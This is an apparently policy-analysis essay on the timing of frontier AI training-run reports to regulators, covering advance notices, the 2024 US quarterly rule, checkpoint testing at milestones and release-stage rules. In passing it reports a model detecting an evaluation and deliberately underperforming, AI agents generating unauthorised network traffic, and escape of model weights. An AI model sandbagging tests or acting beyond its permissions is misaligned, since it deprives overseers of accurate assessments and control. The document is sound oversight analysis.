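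The dates and the computation would fill the main gap in the EU notice, because an authority needs them to work out how much time it has left. Belfield also points out that duration, computation, data and expected ability should be in proportion, so a government can check each against the others. If a notice listed the 100,000-chip cluster and a 90-day run, enough for about 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but gave a total of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about five-sixths of the available computation would be unexplained. The developer might have an innocent reason, such as using the chips for several projects, but the authority would know to ask about the difference.

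Advance notice would also let national cybersecurity agencies help protect the data and the cluster from spies and saboteurs during training. Naming the testers beforehand would create a record to compare with what happens later, for example if a company promised outside testers six weeks and gave them one. Belfield adds that developers also benefit from giving warning, because governments caught by surprise may overreact.

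Belfield rejects the objection that such notices are a burden, arguing that a frontier run is long, expensive and carefully planned, and that companies already hold all of this information. Writing it down would add only a small fraction to the cost of the run. This argument is convincing for dates, chips and computation, because a company must know these before it can start training. It is less convincing for the model's expected ability, because Belfield assumes that companies will have made these predictions to keep their other promises, and a company that signed no such promises may not have made them.

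Keeping these details from competitors is a harder problem. Belfield suggests dividing the information by audience. For example, a company could state publicly that its security is adequate and give the details only to its home government. He also expects no competition law problems if companies report to the public or to governments instead of privately to selected competitors. As for the risk of attack, he argues that the largest clusters are increasingly hard to hide, since satellite images can show gas turbines and connections to power plants.

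Belfield weighs the commercial harm of publishing a run's dates, computation and expected ability against the public benefit, but does not decide which of these should be public. An authority can act on a confidential notice as quickly as on a public one, so a reporting rule can be adopted before that is decided. The authority does need to keep the notices secure, because a leak could prompt rivals to speed up.

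### When plans change

A notice sent three months ahead will often be wrong in some respect. Developers could account for this by reporting ranges. Erben and colleagues propose that developers give their shortest and longest planned durations, and the same could apply to start dates and computation. An authority can then plan for the least favourable case. If a run may start between 40 and 70 days from now and last between 80 and 120 days, the authority has between 120 and 190 days before it ends. The EU guidelines' single figure with two significant digits looks more precise but hides this uncertainty.

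The developer can also amend its notice. EU practice already requires updates in some cases. A developer whose estimate was below the threshold must notify if its plans grow to reach it. A developer that has persuaded the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk must notify again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. But the guidelines set out no similar step for a developer that has already notified and then doubles the planned computation or brings the start of training forward.

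Starting a training run a month early takes a month away from the authority, while a delay gives it more time and requires only an updated date. A sensible rule would let developers postpone or shrink a run with a simple update, but would start a new notice period if they wanted to begin earlier or train on a much larger scale. Otherwise, a developer could file a modest plan months ahead and replace it with a far larger one the day before training.

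The opposite tactic is to file notices for every run the company might carry out, so that the real one is hard to find. If each notice had to name a particular cluster and expired unless training began within, say, 60 days of the stated date, a company could not keep a stock of notices for runs it had no plans to start. These requirements would add little work for the developer, because it has to schedule its chips anyway.

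### Forecasting what the model will be able to do

Plans are at least under the developer's control. The model's abilities are not, but scaling experiments give some indication of them. Developers measure how loss falls as computation rises across their small models, and extend the trend to the full run. A common form of the relationship is

loss = *E* + *A* × *C*<sup>−*α*</sup>,

where *C* is the training computation, *E* is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, and *A* and *α* are constants estimated from the small runs. Suppose *α* is 0.05. Each tenfold increase in computation then cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11%. If that part is 1.00 at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and 0.89 at 10<sup>23</sup>, the developer can predict 0.63 at 10<sup>26</sup>.

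Such forecasts are much better at predicting loss than at predicting what a model can do. Erben and colleagues report that pretraining computation correlates strongly with loss and less strongly with average scores over many tasks, which still allows some prediction of benchmark results. Computation does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. Post-training makes this prediction even harder, because a modest amount of it can greatly improve a particular skill. Forecasts are therefore least reliable when an authority is worried about one dangerous ability, such as helping to design a pathogen.

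The Commission nevertheless accepts forecasts, but only to support a developer's argument that its model poses no systemic risk. The developer should include actual or predicted benchmark results, for example from scaling analyses. Erben and colleagues expect this argument to be difficult before training, when there is no model to test, though the developer could point to similar existing models. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, so an optimistic forecast does not delay them. Developers that accept the classification need not forecast anything, so the Commission has the least information about their models.

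Erben and colleagues mention a 2024 proposal by Chan for "prediction evaluations", in which a developer has to predict a model's later test results from its early ones. Even wrong predictions are useful, because they show the regulator that the developer does not understand how its model will behave, and the regulator can then impose further requirements. If a notice of intent included such predictions, the regulator could check them against the first checkpoints, while most of the training is still to come.

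## Notice at the start of training and reports on a fixed calendar

A notice filed when training starts can report the start date, the site where the chips are running, and their measured speed, replacing estimates in the developer's notice of intent. But its lead time is zero, so the authority can respond only while the run is under way.

The measured speed is useful because the end date depends on it. Suppose a developer plans a 90-day run and expects its chips to achieve 40% of their peak speed. The same computation would take 103 days at 35% and 80 days at 45%. After a few days of measurement, the authority would know how much time it has before the run ends.

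Naming the cluster lets the authority compare the notice with other records. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, proposes a US register of large collections of chips, in which developers would report the hardware they use for each run and cloud providers would report the chips in their data centres. For now, such checks are mostly proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no threshold scheme has an independent technical way to confirm the reported computation or to check that developers have disclosed every relevant run. A start notice is more precise than a notice of intent, but the authority still has to rely on what the developer reports.

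Waiting until the start to notify the authority also makes any later order more expensive for the developer. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a developer with 100,000 chips spends $144 million on computation in the 30 days before a response takes effect. An order that arrived before training would have delayed the run instead. A start notice is therefore most useful as a short confirmation of an earlier notice.

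### The US scheme from 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to (Federal Register, 2023). These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" about current and planned training, but the order set no deadline linked to a stage of training. The interim threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

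Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would require companies to report every quarter on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information about industry's ability to support national defence. BIS would have learned which models companies were building and how they tested and protected them, but the rule would not have let it delay or stop a run. The penalty for not reporting was a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). Running a cluster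 of 100,000 chips costs $10,000 every three minutes at the same assumed price, so the fine alone would have been too small to deter a developer.

The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and his freeze on new regulations paused the proposal, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI* explains. His Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 sets up a voluntary review that asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 30-day period is tied to that release, so the government may not learn about a model until training is over.

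### Best and worst cases under the quarterly rule

The 2024 proposal would have required companies to report on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, though no company ever filed a report under it. Each report was to cover the past quarter and the next six months, so one due on 15 April would have listed every run planned up to 15 October.

The table applies these dates to a 90-day run.

| Company decides to train | Training starts | First report | Lead time *a* (days) | Time left (days) |
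|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 15 April | 15 October | 15 April | 183 | 273 |
| By 15 April | 16 October | 15 July | 93 | 183 |
| 16 April | 15 July | 15 July | 0 | 90 |
| 16 April | 16 May | 15 July | −60 | 30 |
| 16 April | 16 April | 15 July | −90 | 0 |

How much warning BIS received would have depended on when the company decided to train. In the best case, BIS would have learned of a run six months before it began and nine months before it ended. In the worst case, the company would have decided on a run and begun it the day after a report, and BIS would have first learned of it on the day it ended.

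If a company decides *d* days before the start, it may have to wait up to 90 days for the July due date, and the shortest possible lead time is

*a* = *d* − 90.

Under quarterly reporting, a company is certain to report a training run by its start only if it decides on the run at least 90 days ahead. If the start dates of unplanned runs are spread evenly over the quarter, BIS receives the report an average of 45 days after the start, when a 90-day run is half finished.

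A company could hardly start a frontier pretraining run on the day it first thought of the idea, because design and scaling experiments take weeks or months. The fourth row, with a month between decision and start, is a more realistic bad case. A same-day start is more plausible for extra post-training of an existing model, because the company already has the chips, software and weights.

The proposal's wording left a gap for short runs. In the introduction, BIS asked for activities in the past quarter as well as future plans, but the clause on what a notification must identify covered only activities planned for the next six months. A company that relied on that clause might have left out a 60-day run that began on 16 April and ended on 15 June. BIS could easily have corrected this in a final rule.

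The quarterly notification was only an email identifying the activities, and BIS would then send questions about them. Companies had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify anything still unclear. These periods add up to 51 days even if BIS sends every request immediately, and the proposal set no deadline for BIS. BIS would have full answers by 5 June in the best case, 132 days before training, and on 4 September in the worst, 51 days after training ended.

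The same questions would use up much of the time left after a start notice. An authority that waited for all the answers would not begin to decide until day 51 of a 90-day run, with 57% of the training done. A standard form that companies complete and send with the first notice would avoid most of this delay.

A fixed calendar has an advantage over a start notice when a company reports no runs. Under the proposal, a company that had reported once and had no further activities to report had to confirm this in writing for each of the next seven quarters. To hide a run, it would have had to make a false statement to the government. When a rule requires only a notice at the start of each run, the authority can't tell a company that is hiding a run from one that has none.

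### How often should developers report?

BIS asked for comments on the quarterly schedule, and trade associations wanted fewer reports. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, and SIIA (2024), a software industry association, asked for one or two reports a year, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted only one. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30.

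They objected mainly to the work involved. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. All three groups thought this was too low, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce pointed out that each report would need input from engineers, testers, business planners and lawyers. But even at ten times BIS's estimate, and assuming $200 an hour, reporting would cost each company about $670,000 a year, roughly the cost of running 100,000 chips for three and a half hours. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported quarterly reports and also judged their cost minimal compared with the cost of developing large models.

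The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, found quarterly reports generally appropriate but recommended that the interval stay proportional to the typical length of large training runs. It also wanted companies to report unexpected developments between the regular dates. A company that unexpectedly decided on a run above the threshold would have to tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week.

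The table compares these schedules and a monthly one. All entries use the six-month planning horizon and count a business week as seven days.

| Schedule | First report of a run begun the day after a due date | State of a 90-day run by then | Lead time for a run planned a year ahead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | After 12 months | Ended 9 months earlier | −6 to 6 |
| Twice a year | After 6 months | Ended 3 months earlier | 0 to 6 |
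| Quarterly | After 3 months | Just ending | 3 to 6 |
| Monthly | After 1 month | One-third complete | 5 to 6 |
| Quarterly, with unplanned runs reported within a week | After 7 days | 8% complete | 3 to 6 |

Annual reports can come too late even when companies plan carefully. If a company reports each January on the runs it plans for the next six months, a 90-day run planned for September won't appear in a report until the following January, after it has ended. The longer deadline that CCIA requested would add to the delay, since a full round of questions would take 81 days instead of 51.

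CCIA suggested a better way to reduce the reporting work, which was to let companies simply confirm that an activity they had already reported was continuing unchanged. This would shorten reports without delaying notice of new runs.

If reports are due every *q* days, a run of *L* days that starts just after one report will be *q*/*L* complete at the next, provided *q* is at most *L*. MIRI's proportional rule keeps this worst-case fraction constant by setting *q* to a fixed share of *L*. To hear of every run by the time it is one-third complete, an authority needs reports every 30 days when runs last 90 days, every 10 days when they last 30, and about every 3 days when they last 10.

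The extra notice for unplanned runs is the more important of MIRI's two recommendations, because reports every three days would be impractical. With a week's grace to file the notice, an authority would still have 83 days of a 90-day run left, and companies have to file only when something has changed. The notice also removes what MIRI described as an incentive to start risky runs right after a report. But a week's grace would leave only three days of a 10-day run, so for runs that short the rule would have to require notice before the start.

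MIRI doubted that companies could always predict their activity six months ahead, and expected that shorter intervals would probably become necessary as AI began to speed up AI research. It suggested that BIS track how accurately companies predict their own plans. BIS could then have used this record to adjust the interval, and a company whose runs were repeatedly missing from its forecasts would have had to explain why.

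Other commenters wanted exceptions to the calendar for particular events. Chaudhry, writing for the Future of Life Institute, asked that companies report unforeseen abilities within a week of discovery, because important developments can happen within days. Encode Justice's *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a model before release. Under the quarterly schedule, BIS might not have learned of this for two and a half months.

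Encode Justice, a youth movement, wanted BIS to be able to request information in the two weeks before or after a new large training run. If a company had already reported the run, BIS could use this power to get the firm date and cluster details that a start notice would contain. It would not help with an unplanned run, because BIS wouldn't know to ask.

### When does training start?

A rule that times notice from the start of training must define that start, and the two US documents did this differently. Executive Order 14110 counted the operations used to train a model. The 2024 proposal counted the operations in a run, defined as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including fine-tuning. CCIA found the definition unclear and asked BIS to list activities that companies would not have to report.

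Whether pretraining and reinforcement learning count as one run could decide if a company has to report at all. Suppose it pretrains a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and then adds 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> of reinforcement learning. If these are separate runs, neither reaches the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. If they are one run, the total is 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the run began on the first day of pretraining. On the 100,000-chip cluster used in earlier examples, that is 26 days before the start of the reinforcement learning that takes it over the threshold.

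Under the European Commission's guidelines, as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a model's life cycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run" and includes everything the developer does to the model afterwards. This prevents a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting its training into small pieces. But a large extension months later has no start date of its own, although MIRI notes that post-training can produce large improvements faster than pretraining does.

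The guidelines generally presume that modifying an existing model produces a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model that took 90 days to train, that threshold would be 30 days on the same cluster. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly changed a model's abilities with far less computation. A regulator could still use the one-third test to require a new notice when a developer greatly extends its own model, as long as it did not treat smaller changes as harmless.

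Continuous training is harder to fit into any of these rules. If a company updates a model every day as new data arrives, it could call almost any day the start. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring notice when a developer commits resources. This rule could be adapted so that a developer gives notice when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. That commitment has a date even when the training has no clear start.

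The set period, *W*, turns the compute threshold into a minimum number of chips. A programme crosses the threshold Θ within *W* seconds if

*N* × *p* × *u* × *W* ≥ Θ,

where *N* × *p* × *u* is, as before, the speed that all the chips together achieve in practice. Take the chips from the earlier examples, which perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in practice. With a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> and a period of six months, the duty applies to any company that commits about 16,000 of them to continuous training. A one-year period halves the number to 8,000, and a three-month period doubles it to 32,000. A developer can do this calculation before it trains anything.

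The rule would also have to specify what counts as a commitment. Approving a budget, signing a contract for cloud capacity and assigning chips to a project all leave dated records. A company that owns its cluster might need no new contract, so the assignment of chips is the safest of these to rely on. The rule should also add together successive programmes that train the same weights. Otherwise a company could stay under the threshold by committing to two months at a time.

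A single notice of commitment soon goes out of date if the programme has no planned end. Fixed-calendar reports suit this case because they don't depend on a start date. Each quarter, the developer could report how much computation it had added to the model and how much it expected to add in the next six months, along with any change in the number of chips. If it planned to double its chips the week after a report, it would still have to give separate notice, as MIRI recommended for unplanned runs.

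## Reports at milestones during training

A milestone report is due when a training run reaches a set point, which can be defined by computation used, abilities shown or days elapsed. Quarterly reports are due on fixed dates, however far the run has progressed. By the time a run reaches a milestone, a partly trained model exists, so the developer can report test results as well as plans.

### Computation, ability or time

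Computation is the easiest trigger to check. Developers always know how much they have used, the Commission's guidelines already require them to keep count, and an authority can compare the total with the number of chips. Reports tied to computation also come more often when a developer speeds up. If a 96-day run has a report due at each sixth of its planned computation, the reports come every 16 days at a steady pace. If the developer doubles its chips on day 48, the run ends on day 72 and the remaining reports come every 8 days. If reports were instead due every 16 days regardless of computation, the developer would do a third of the run's computation between its reports on days 48 and 64, and finish on day 72.

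A trigger based on computation misses gains in ability that need little extra computation, such as those from better algorithms or a short phase of reinforcement learning. It also produces no report when a run stalls, so the authority can't tell a stalled run from a hidden one.

A reporting trigger based on dangerous abilities applies however the model acquired them. But finding those abilities requires testing, so the trigger depends on a schedule of tests set by computation or time. The tests can also miss an ability if nobody thought to look for it or if the model performs badly on purpose. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms.

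With a time trigger, both sides know the due date, and a missing report is an obvious breach. But a developer can finish a short run without filing a report, such as a 10-day run when reports are due every 16 days.

A rule could therefore require developers to run a test and submit a report after each sixth of the planned computation or every 16 days, whichever comes first. If a result was worrying, they would have to submit a fuller report within days.

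### Why doublings leave half the run unreported

Testing schedules based on computation often set milestones at multiples, such as each doubling or fourfold increase. The table applies both schedules to a 96-day run that uses computation at a steady rate and ends exactly on a milestone. It starts when the developer has used 1/64 of the total.

| Report due | Days of reports before completion | Longest gap (days) |
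|---|---|---|
| At each fourfold increase | 1.5, 6, 24 | 72 |
| At each doubling | 1.5, 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 | 48 |
| Every 16 days | 16, 32, 48, 64, 80 | 16 |

If reports are due at each doubling, the last two before completion come on days 24 and 48, so the second half of the run passes without a report. Four of the six reports arrive in the first 12 days, when there is least to learn. Reporting at equal time intervals takes one fewer report and never leaves a gap of more than 16 days.

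Few runs will end exactly on a doubling, but this shortens the longest gap between reports only a little. That gap is always at least a third of the run, and it is that short only when the last doubling comes two-thirds of the way through. On the 100,000-chip cluster from earlier examples, doublings counted from the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would fall on about days 3, 6, 12, 23, 46 and 93. The sixth report would come three days before the run ends.

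Doublings are still a sensible way to space experiments on how ability grows with computation. If loss follows the curve described earlier, with *α* = 0.05, each doubling of computation cuts the removable part of the loss by about 3.4%. The developer should then expect roughly as much proportional improvement between days 24 and 48 as in the whole second half of the run.

An authority's response time, however, is measured in days. If a dangerous ability appears on day 50, a developer reporting at doublings would not have to mention it until training ends. A developer reporting at equal steps would report it on day 64, and a 30-day response would take effect on day 94, just before training ends.

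Reporting at each doubling also works badly for post-training. If reinforcement learning takes up the last fifth of the 96 days, it begins on about day 77, and the developer finishes it without reaching another doubling. With equal steps, the developer would report on day 80. A report due at the start of reinforcement learning would be even better, because the base model is complete by then and the developer has a natural opportunity to wait.

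### How to test a checkpoint

Testing a checkpoint while the run continues takes six main steps:

1. Copy the latest checkpoint to separate chips. A model with 1 trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At 10 gigabytes a second, copying it takes a little over three minutes.
2. Record how much computation went into the checkpoint, along with a digital fingerprint of the file, so that an inspector can later confirm which version the testers used.
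3. Measure its loss on text that the developer kept out of training, and compare the result with the forecast.
4. Give the copy a short course of post-training so that it can follow instructions and use software tools.
5. Test it for the abilities of concern, with good prompts, suitable tools and several attempts at each task.
6. Compare the scores with the forecast and with a preset alert level, then report.

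Without the fourth step, the results can be badly misleading. A base model has learned to continue text, so it may respond to a difficult question by writing more questions, even when it has the knowledge to answer. Post-training teaches it to answer questions, work through long problems and use tools. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining also lacks the improvement that usually comes towards the end of training, when developers adjust the weights in smaller and smaller steps. Testers can imitate this stage by briefly training the copy further.

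However, a base model has usually not learned to refuse dangerous requests, so it may reveal knowledge that the released version would withhold. This helps testers, but they still can't observe skills that the model will acquire only in post-training.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation (testing that doesn't underestimate what a model can do) as a common feature of developers' policies. The EU Code also requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test.

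An alert level has to allow for both incomplete post-training and progress before the next results arrive. Suppose that a score of 60 on some test marks a dangerous ability, that a roughly post-trained checkpoint scores 10 points lower than it would after full post-training, and that scores rise by at most half a point a day. Testing takes six days, and tests begin every 16 days. The score could rise by 11 points before the next results arrive, so the alert level should be 60 − 10 − 11 = 39. With 48 days between tests, the possible rise is 27 points and the alert level falls to 23. Wide spacing leads to more false alarms because the developer has to react to much lower scores.

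Testing time also delays the response. If results from the day-64 checkpoint arrive on day 70, a 30-day response takes effect on day 100, four days after training ends. The developer can avoid this by sending its loss figures and automated test results immediately and the rest later.

### What developers must do during training in 2026

In the EU, developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's safety duties. Signatories must run "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests, at "appropriate trigger points" throughout the model's life. They choose these points themselves, for example by time, training computation or development stage, but must describe and justify them in a written safety framework. If the results are worrying, they must test more thoroughly or carry out a full risk assessment, and they may continue development only if they judge the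 risks acceptable.

A signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. This gives the AI Office some warning of dangerous abilities, though not for a particular training run.

The Code doesn't require developers to send mid-training results to the AI Office automatically. Developers must submit the main report on a model by the time they place the model on the market, and the AI Office may allow a further 15 business days if it receives an interim report. But the AI Office can ask signatories for a detailed description of their tests and results. If it knew when a run would pass each trigger point, it could get milestone reports by requesting the results each time.

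The AI Office may learn the trigger points late. A signatory has four weeks after notifying the Commission to approve its framework, and another five business days to give the AI Office access to it. If a company new to the rules notifies the Commission on day 11, as in the earlier example, the AI Office could receive the framework on day 46, almost halfway through a 96-day run. This delay would not occur if the company already had an approved framework on file.

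The Code separately requires developers to report serious incidents, including those that occur during development. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of its weights, the developer must report it within five days of becoming aware of the model's involvement. The five-day period therefore does not start if the developer fails to recognise that involvement.

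An earlier draft of the Code proposed specific milestones, including every two- to fourfold increase in "effective compute", as quoted in Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”*. This measure counts better algorithms as extra computation, so a run with algorithms twice as efficient counts double. The final text lets the developer choose the interval.

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its earlier policies required testing after a fourfold increase in effective computation. They also committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 replaced that approach in February 2026.

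Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, schedules public risk reports every three to six months. The company must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. A checkpoint that nobody has used does not start this 30-day period, so a three-month run could begin and end without triggering a report. Anthropic does monitor its models earlier, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers monitoring during training and a review before internal deployment.

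OpenAI's commitments on timing are looser. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says risk assessment "may take place" during development, which allows testing mid-run but doesn't commit OpenAI to it. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does, however, require safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of ability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI can meet that requirement only if it tests early enough to notice that a model has reached that level. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the framework. This suggests that a developer can hold back a stage of training when it sees a reason to.

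Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. The company's *Frontier safety* page describes protocols for detecting dangerous levels of ability "throughout the model lifecycle". *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, from 2025, explained in more detail that the company would run "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold and, where appropriate, assess risks before and during training.

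### A supervisor with two clocks

Developers keep most of these records themselves, including the dates when one phase of training ends and another begins. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a proposal published in October, would give that job to an independent supervisor inside each leading AI company.

For every new generation of model, the supervisor would measure how long the company takes to build it, from the start of training until it is ready for release. The supervisor would also measure how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review that an independent body has defined in advance. It would time the building in stages, from the first training run to release, so that the company could not shorten the measured time by reporting a later start. Until such a supervisor exists, the company would measure both durations itself and publish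 the results with its definitions.

The published numbers would come too late to serve as milestone reports, since nobody knows the building time until building ends. The supervisor's log would be more useful because it would record each stage as it began, and regulators could use it to check the dates in a developer's reports. After a few generations, regulators would also have measured figures for run length and testing time instead of outsiders' estimates.

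Rosenbacke and colleagues don't set a safe ratio between the two durations, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality. They are more concerned about "review debt", which builds up when a company starts the next model before it has dealt with important findings about the last one. They propose that each company publish a rule in advance stating what it must finish before the next consequential step. Applied within a run, such a rule could require the developer to finish testing the base model before starting large-scale reinforcement learning.

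Rosenbacke and colleagues' main evidence on timing is a single case. In May 2026, OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A two-month delay would take up more than 60% of a 96-day run. The case also suggests that a milestone report can contain the right facts without anyone recognising their importance. Rosenbacke and colleagues otherwise support their proposal with governance theory and comparisons with fields such as banking and aviation, which they accept do not prove that it would work. Three of the four also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

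### The cost of repeated tests

Developers may object that frequent tests slow training and take up skilled staff. Inference Magazine made a similar argument against the draft Code's milestones, warning that bringing out a model's full abilities was starting to take significant computation and time.

The strength of the objection depends on whether training has to stop during the tests. If a developer with 100,000 chips stops for six days at each of five milestones, it loses 30 days, worth $144 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. If training continues, the developer pays only for the tests. If the short course of post-training at each checkpoint takes 1% of the computation used so far, five equally spaced checkpoints would use 2.5% of the run's computation, or about $12 million. If each report also took 500 hours of staff time at $200 an hour, the five reports would add $500,000.

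Full post-training for every checkpoint would use much more computation than brief tests. If it took 20% of total computation, the share estimated for DeepSeek-R1, it would add a quarter to the computation behind each checkpoint, and post-training all five would use over 60% as much computation as pretraining. The objection is therefore strong against complete testing at every milestone and against rules that stop the run each time, but weak against brief tests on a copy.

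Automation makes frequent testing more practical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company moved to scalable evaluations partly because it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Automated tests are weaker at finding unexpected behaviour, and the EU Code requires open-ended testing for this in a full assessment. A developer could run automated tests every 16 days and save its expert testers for the midpoint and the start of reinforcement learning. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also considers how to identify the training runs that need more extensive evaluation, and which early indicators might warn of new abilities.

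Developers could also reduce the work by reporting only when results depart from the forecast. Before training, the developer would file its expected dates, computation and abilities, much as Belfield proposes, along with the size of error that would trigger a report. The permitted error has to be small, or a large advance could go unreported. On the loss curve used earlier, a removable loss 2% below the forecast is equivalent to about 1.5 times as much computation. The developer would also need separate forecasts for individual skills.

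Reporting only surprises has two weaknesses. A developer that forecasts a very wide range will never have anything to report, so the authority would have to approve the range before training begins. And when no report comes, the authority can't tell whether the results matched the forecast or the developer skipped the tests. A one-line confirmation at each milestone, with the checkpoint's fingerprint and test scores attached, would remove that doubt with almost no extra work. The tests have to continue even when every earlier result has matched the forecast, because abilities may change suddenly with scale, a possibility Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own risk assessment.

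## Reports after training is complete

A completion report comes too late to affect the run, but the authority may still influence what the company does with the model. Its chances of doing so depend on whether the report is due when training ends, when staff first use the model, or when the company releases it, and these dates can be months apart.

### What happens before release

Developers often give selected partners access to a model before the public, and some models are never released publicly. According to Scientific American, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026 but declined to release it publicly because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. A reporting duty that began with public release would not have covered it.

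Staff inside the company can use a new model as soon as it works. Suppose a training run lasts 90 days and staff start using the model a week after it ends. Partners get access on day 150 and the public on day 180. Suppose also that the company starts a 90-day run for the model's successor on the day staff first use the model.

| Event | Day | Successor's training completed |
|---|---|---|
| Training ends | 90 | Not started |
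| First use inside the company | 97 | 0% |
| 30 days before release to partners | 120 | 26% |
| Release to partners | 150 | 59% |
| Public release | 180 | 92% |

An authority that first learned of the model at its public release would have a week before the successor was finished. Few companies would be ready to start another large run so soon, but their staff could meanwhile use the new model to write code and run experiments for the next one.

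### Rules that take effect near release

Executive Order 14409, a voluntary US scheme from June 2026, lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a "covered frontier model" before they release it to partners. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA must develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which models are covered. A developer can't take that test until it has a model, and the access provision the firm describes creates no duty before or during training.

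According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14 days. In the example above, a 90-day window would open on day 60, a month before training ended, when the government could in principle examine a checkpoint. A 14-day window would open on day 136, when the successor would be 43% complete.

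The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted by Tech Policy Press). OpenAI said within days that it would take part anyway (Dent 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The administration finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders therefore could not check whether the administration was asking for anything earlier.

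California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is binding. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they disclose. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. On the default schedule, a company that starts using a model internally just after sending one summary could use it for almost three months before the next is due.

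SB 53 applies to a developer that has started training a model it intends to train with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a large company may need a published framework during the run. But the company doesn't have to tell the state that the run has begun. The state is most likely to hear of a run in progress if something goes wrong, because developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, which probably don't require developers to report the start of a run either. Ziosi adds that California still has to respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. That could happen inside a company without any release.

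Congress is considering a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, outlines its main provisions:

- The bill would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
- Large developers would publish a safety framework and report incidents.
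- The very largest would also hire licensed outside verifiers to make ongoing assessments.

Restrepo's outline includes no notice before or during a run. A verifier making ongoing assessments might still learn of a run. The Commerce Department would also write rules on what the frameworks must contain, and those rules could require a timetable for reports. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

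A proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would have companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This would cover some of what happens before release.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

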